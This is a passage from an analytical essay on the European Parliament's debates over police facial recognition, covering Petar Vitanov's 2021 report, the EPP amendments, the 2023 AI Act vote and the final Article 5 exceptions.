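The biggest difference is that the campaign also wanted to stop organisations such as supermarkets and football clubs from scanning their visitors' faces, which the resolution left to existing data protection law. The resolution was broader in one respect, because its moratorium was not limited to public spaces, on which the campaign concentrated. Neither would have banned simple verification, such as at a passport gate.

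The campaign also defined "biometric mass surveillance", a term Parliament had left undefined. Its definition covers any "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" processing of biometric data, such as scanning everyone in a public place. Under that definition, the resolution's permanent ban would cover every live camera with a watchlist. Patrick Breyer, who had proposed the ban, publicly supported the campaign and probably understood the term this way, but the other members who voted for the text may not have.

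### How the campaign treated the vote

Before the vote, the campaign's organisations lobbied to keep the committee's text intact. On 4 October 2021, EDRi (2021) and 41 other human rights organisations asked members to reject amendments that they said would enable biometric mass surveillance and discriminatory predictive policing. After the vote, Reclaim Your Face's *Our voices have been heard* called the result "a huge victory for human rights". The campaign called the permanent ban the best part and wanted Parliament's negotiators to carry it into the AI Act.

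The campaign overstated the moratorium when it told supporters that if police could not prove facial identification compatible with fundamental rights, "it must be banned". Parliament's text does not call for a ban in that case, although a suspension whose conditions nobody can meet would have much the same effect.

The campaign also presented the vote as proof that Parliament had listened to it. It may well have helped defeat the amendments, but it cannot have inspired the main provisions, because Ciuhodaru's moratorium and Breyer's ban had both been proposed by the summer of 2020, months before the campaign launched. But EDRi, the network behind the campaign, had published its own call for a ban in May 2020, so it could have influenced Breyer's wording.

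Vitanov agreed with much of what the campaign wanted, but there is no sign that he belonged to it. Its page on the vote lists four members of Parliament as supporters (Breyer, Marcel Kolaja, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Kateřina Konečná). He did not sign the letter that 40 members sent to the Commission on 15 April 2021, although Ciuhodaru did. A second letter followed a day later with 35 signatures. Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021) counts 61 different signatories across the two, so Vitanov could be one of the 21 who signed only the second. The names of people who signed the citizens' initiative are confidential, so it is unknown whether he signed it as a private person.

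On the day of the debate, Vitanov signed a letter to fellow members, *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (Breyer, Vitanov, Ernst and colleagues, 2021), which urged Parliament to reject the amendments and pointed to the civil society organisations' appeal. The 25 signatories, who included Breyer and Kolaja, argued that people who constantly feel watched "cannot freely and courageously stand up for their rights" and called outright for a ban on biometric mass surveillance of public spaces. Vitanov was more guarded in the chamber that day. He spoke of legislation that could "possibly ban or prohibit" applications incompatible with fundamental rights, and did not use the campaign's phrase "biometric mass surveillance".

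## Police use: the objections, his replies and the law that followed

In the debate of 4 October 2021, Vitanov's main opponents wanted police to use facial recognition for serious crimes under strict conditions. They objected that a ban would rule out the good uses along with the bad. Hardly anyone asked for police use without limits.

### The case for police use

Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, began with the case of Peter R. de Vries, a Dutch journalist whom gunmen had killed that summer. According to the European Parliament's record, she said that police had caught the suspects within an hour thanks to advanced camera systems, and that the men would have got away without this technology. She also mentioned child abuse investigations in one German state, where police had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in a year, more than one officer could look through in 2,000 years.

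Johansson argued more broadly that victims also have fundamental rights, including the right to life, and that police need modern tools to protect them. She denied that Parliament had to choose between rights and safety, saying, "We are capable of doing both."

Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian who spoke for the EPP, thought it "too easy to argue for moratoria or bans" without considering what officers face. He wanted to judge each use in context, by whether it was necessary and proportionate, limited in time and place, subject to democratic oversight and, where needed, authorised in advance. Javier Zarzalejos, also of the EPP, opposed absolute prohibitions and preferred safeguards such as a judge's prior authorisation. Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian member of the group, would allow the technology to be used to search for a missing child, prevent a concrete and immediate terrorist threat, or find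 the perpetrators of serious crimes.

This is a strong case. Suppose a judge lets police look for one abducted child at a railway station for six hours, while 100,000 people walk past the cameras. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the chance of any false alert is about 10%. A watchlist of 1,000 people would produce about 100 false alerts in the same crowd. The real risk in the search for the child would be somewhat higher, because software confuses children more easily than adults, but it would still be small. Vitanov's argument from error is therefore much weaker against a search like this than against a permanent camera with a long watchlist. His argument from anonymity is also much weaker if police delete everybody else's template.

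### What the examples prove

The de Vries case does not show that police need facial recognition. By Johansson's own account, they had only a fragment of the getaway car's registration number, so they were using the cameras to look for a car. A number plate is not biometric data, and none of the bans in Vitanov's report would have stopped police from reading one. If anything, the arrests show that police can sometimes find suspects very quickly without facial recognition. Vitanov did not point this out in his closing speech.

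The German example is more relevant, since police may use facial recognition to sort through seized pictures. The moratorium made an exception for identifying victims, but it would have stopped police from identifying the abusers in the same pictures, which is a real drawback. Zarzalejos said that investigators of child abuse have to identify both, and Vitanov did not respond.

Fabienne Keller, a French liberal, gave the best example when she said that facial recognition had helped investigators identify, locate and arrest suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. She gave no details, so it is hard to tell how much the technology contributed. But if she was right, police had already used it successfully in a way that the moratorium would suspend.

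### The EPP's three amendments

The EPP's amendments concerned paragraphs 24, 27 and 31 of the report, as Parltrack records. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* (2021) describes what each would have changed:

- In paragraph 24, the EPP removed the opposition to predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crimes or offenders. Police would instead use it with "the utmost caution", once safeguards against bias were in place.
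- In paragraph 27, it replaced the moratorium on facial identification with a call for better technical standards, and for stronger democratic oversight so that police would use the technology only when necessary and proportionate.
- In paragraph 31, it allowed exceptions to the ban on mass surveillance when "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior authorisation and strict limits on place and time. The Commission would stop funding only those surveillance projects that were inconsistent with EU and national law.

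The change to paragraph 27 was probably the most important. Under the moratorium, police had to wait until the standards were good enough, whereas the EPP would have let them use the systems while the standards improved. Only the amendment to paragraph 31 mentions a judge, so the guarantee Zarzalejos praised might not have covered a detective searching a photo database. The new funding rule was also weak, since the Commission should not be funding illegal projects anyway.

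Parliament rejected all three on 5 October. Rogal (2021) reported in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* that all but seven EPP members then voted against the whole report, while the S&D, Renew Europe and Greens/EFA groups backed it without exception. But Maite Pagazaurtundúa, a Spanish member of Renew Europe, had said in the debate that she was unsure about the moratorium, although she wanted strict judicial control of facial recognition.

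### Vitanov's replies in 2021

In his closing speech, Vitanov granted that AI benefits law enforcement and that every speaker had mentioned fundamental rights. He then divided the members into two groups and called the choice between their positions political. His own group wanted to protect rights by not letting police use "unreliable" applications. The other wanted to let police use the same applications under certain conditions, and believed this would protect unconditional rights.

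Agence Europe quoted Vitanov as opposing "the illegal application of AI", but the official record has "unreliable" instead of "illegal". The recorded word makes his argument a claim about how well the technology works, whereas the quoted version would make it circular, because the members were debating what ought to be illegal.

This is a good point, because a judge can decide whether police have sufficient reason to look for somebody but cannot make the software more accurate. Judicial approval does not help a person whom the software misidentifies. But the argument depends on the software being unreliable, which is much less true of the best live systems today. Lawmakers can also require accuracy, for example by forbidding police to use software that fails an independent test.

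The claim about unconditional rights is harder to defend. After the vote, Vitanov said that fundamental rights were unconditional, "no ifs, no maybes", as Rogal reported. A few are, such as the right not to be tortured. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit privacy, free expression and assembly if the limits have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate. Vitanov's own report allowed a limit of this kind, since it let police identify victims of crime. He would have done better to argue that scanning whole crowds is always disproportionate, which is close to what Parliament held about mass surveillance in paragraph 6.

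In his opening speech, Vitanov had said he was confident that members would put fundamental rights above technical progress and even above safety, since "there cannot be any security without freedom". This is a fair warning about governments that abuse their powers, but it does not show that a six-hour search for one child would make anybody less free. Johansson could also have answered that people who fear being murdered are not free either.

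He ended with the example of a single mother who works 12 hours a day and cannot afford to leave a poor neighbourhood, and challenged his opponents to convince her that her children were potential criminals. The example is moving, but it concerns predictive policing, where software might treat the children as risks because of where they live. It has little to do with cameras used to find people already on a watchlist. It answers the EPP's amendment to paragraph 24, but not the other two.

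In the official record, Vitanov says "I urge you not to reject all of the amendments tabled", because they would significantly alter the spirit of the report. He clearly meant the opposite, since that is a reason to reject them and he had signed a letter that same day asking members to do so.

The letter, *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!*, is also the closest he came to answering the proposal for court-authorised use. Its signatories called the EPP's procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen" and a "fig leaf" for mass surveillance. They said there was no example of real-time biometric surveillance preventing a terrorist attack, and that the EU's Court of Justice had consistently annulled the indiscriminate bulk processing of personal data.

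Neither argument is conclusive. Few European police forces had used live facial recognition by 2021, so the lack of successes was weak evidence, and preventing attacks was only one of the uses the EPP had in mind. London's police have since made more than 900 arrests in one year with the help of live facial recognition. The Court of Justice did annul the EU's data retention directive in 2014. But in an October 2020 ruling that the letter does not mention, it accepted that governments facing a serious threat to national security could order the general retention of phone and internet records for a limited time, if a court or independent body could review the order. Faces are arguably more sensitive than phone records, but the Court's conditions resemble the EPP's.

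### The rematch of June 2023

When Parliament debated the AI Act on 13 June 2023, the same dispute concerned binding law. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Brando Benifei, an Italian from Vitanov's S&D group, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, wrote the report. Parltrack's *18 Shadow reports of Petar VITANOV* lists Vitanov as a shadow rapporteur, a member who follows and negotiates a file for a political group. He also spoke for the S&D in the plenary debate. His formal part in shaping Parliament's position was therefore smaller than in 2021.

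In May, the committees had rejected an EPP amendment to allow live identification in exceptional cases. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, the EPP had then obtained a compromise that let investigators search recorded footage if a court authorised it. The week before the debate, the EPP surprised other groups by again proposing exceptions that would allow live identification to search for missing persons, locate suspects in serious crimes and prevent terrorist threats. The exceptions came from the Commission's original proposal.

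Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, made the emotional case for them. He said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, according to the official record of the debate, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). The figure covers only children who were killed, but it shows why speed matters. It also shows a difficulty with the narrow search, because police can use live cameras within three hours only if the cameras and software are already in place. A city that wants this option has to build the whole system in advance, and a later government could then use it for something else.

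Vitanov instead warned that the EPP's amendments would water down the committees' agreement until the bans became "meaningless", and then told a story about a Pentagon project. Engineers had built an AI system to detect people, and eight soldiers tried to get past it. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, others used cardboard boxes, and one disguised himself as a tree. The system detected none of them, because nobody had trained it on people behaving like that.

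He concluded that people who want to hide from AI "will always find a way to do so", while the innocent suffer. Agence Europe's version of this remark is close to the official record. The story is about detecting human beings, not recognising faces, and a suspect somersaulting through a railway station would attract attention even without AI. Some criminals will certainly avoid the cameras or cover their faces, but the arrests in London show that many do not. More importantly, an abducted child is not trying to hide, so his argument does not address the exception that Lenaers had put first.

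Vitanov then repeated his 2021 passage on discrimination almost word for word, including the mention of the committee's trip to Washington. He did not discuss whether a judge's authorisation could make a narrow search acceptable.

Patrick Breyer gave a much better answer. He said the supposed exceptions were an illusion because thousands of people are always wanted under court orders. If police can switch on a camera to look for any one of them, they will hardly ever have to switch it off. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, also feared that exceptions for terrorists and missing children would gradually extend to other suspects. A strict limit on the place and duration of each search would partly answer this objection if judges enforced it.

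Zarzalejos complained that whenever anybody raised a legitimate security concern, opponents brought up China to silence the debate. He said the discussion was about European states under the rule of law, not China or Russia. His complaint was reasonable in 2023 but looks weaker since Hungary's 2025 law on Pride marches.

On 14 June, Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and adopted its position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament wanted to ban everyone, including companies, from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, and to allow searches of recorded footage only with a court's authorisation and for specific serious crimes.

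### What became law

Parliament then had to negotiate with the national governments, most of which wanted police to keep the technology. In December 2023, Parliament gave up the complete ban on live identification. The member states adopted the final text on 21 May 2024 (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2024).

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

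- searching for missing persons, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

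Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, with limits on time, place and the people covered. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use, though in an emergency police can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete all the data and results. Police may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on a match alone.

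These rules are very close to what the EPP had asked for. They allow all three of Sokol's uses and include nearly all of Vandenkendelaere's conditions. Breyer's objection still has some force, because suspects in 16 kinds of crime are a large group and the Act sets no maximum length for a watchlist.

Vitanov's side got some of what it wanted. The ban applies by default, and the exceptions apply only where a member state passes a law to permit them, so any country can keep a complete ban. The Act also prohibits two practices that the 2021 resolution had attacked: building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did, and predicting solely from a person's profile or personality that they will commit a crime. The second rule could help the children in Vitanov's example, though it does not cover predictions about neighbourhoods.

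| | Parliament, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face identification by police in public | Moratorium, and a ban where it leads to mass surveillance | Ban | Ban with three exceptions, if national law permits them |
| Live face identification by companies in public | Not covered | Ban | No ban, but data protection law applies |
| Police searches of recorded footage | Moratorium | Only for serious crimes, with a court's authorisation | Allowed for any crime, usually with authorisation |

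The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Countries differ in how they use the choice the Act gives them. In 2025, for instance, Sweden's government proposed letting its police use live facial recognition under the exceptions. Denmark is not bound by these police rules, and Ireland is only partly bound, because both have opt-outs from EU justice policy.

In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions, which help determine when a search counts as live. The Commission generally considers a delay significant if the person has probably left the place by the time the system identifies them. Hungarian police might therefore be using a live system if they photographed a marcher and received a name while the march was still going on. The Act would then forbid the search, because attending a banned march is not among the 16 kinds of crime.

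The Act sets looser rules for retrospective searches. It classes them as high-risk and forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Police looking for a suspect must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

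This exemption covers the kind of search that led to the best-documented wrongful arrests. A European force could probably search for the identity of an unknown suspect on video, as Detroit police did in Porcha Woodruff's case, without asking a judge. The rule against relying on the match alone might not have protected her either, because the victim also picked her photograph from a line-up. The Act therefore restricts live cameras most, although Vitanov's strongest evidence of harm concerned searches like these.

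These looser rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, along with other obligations for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest.
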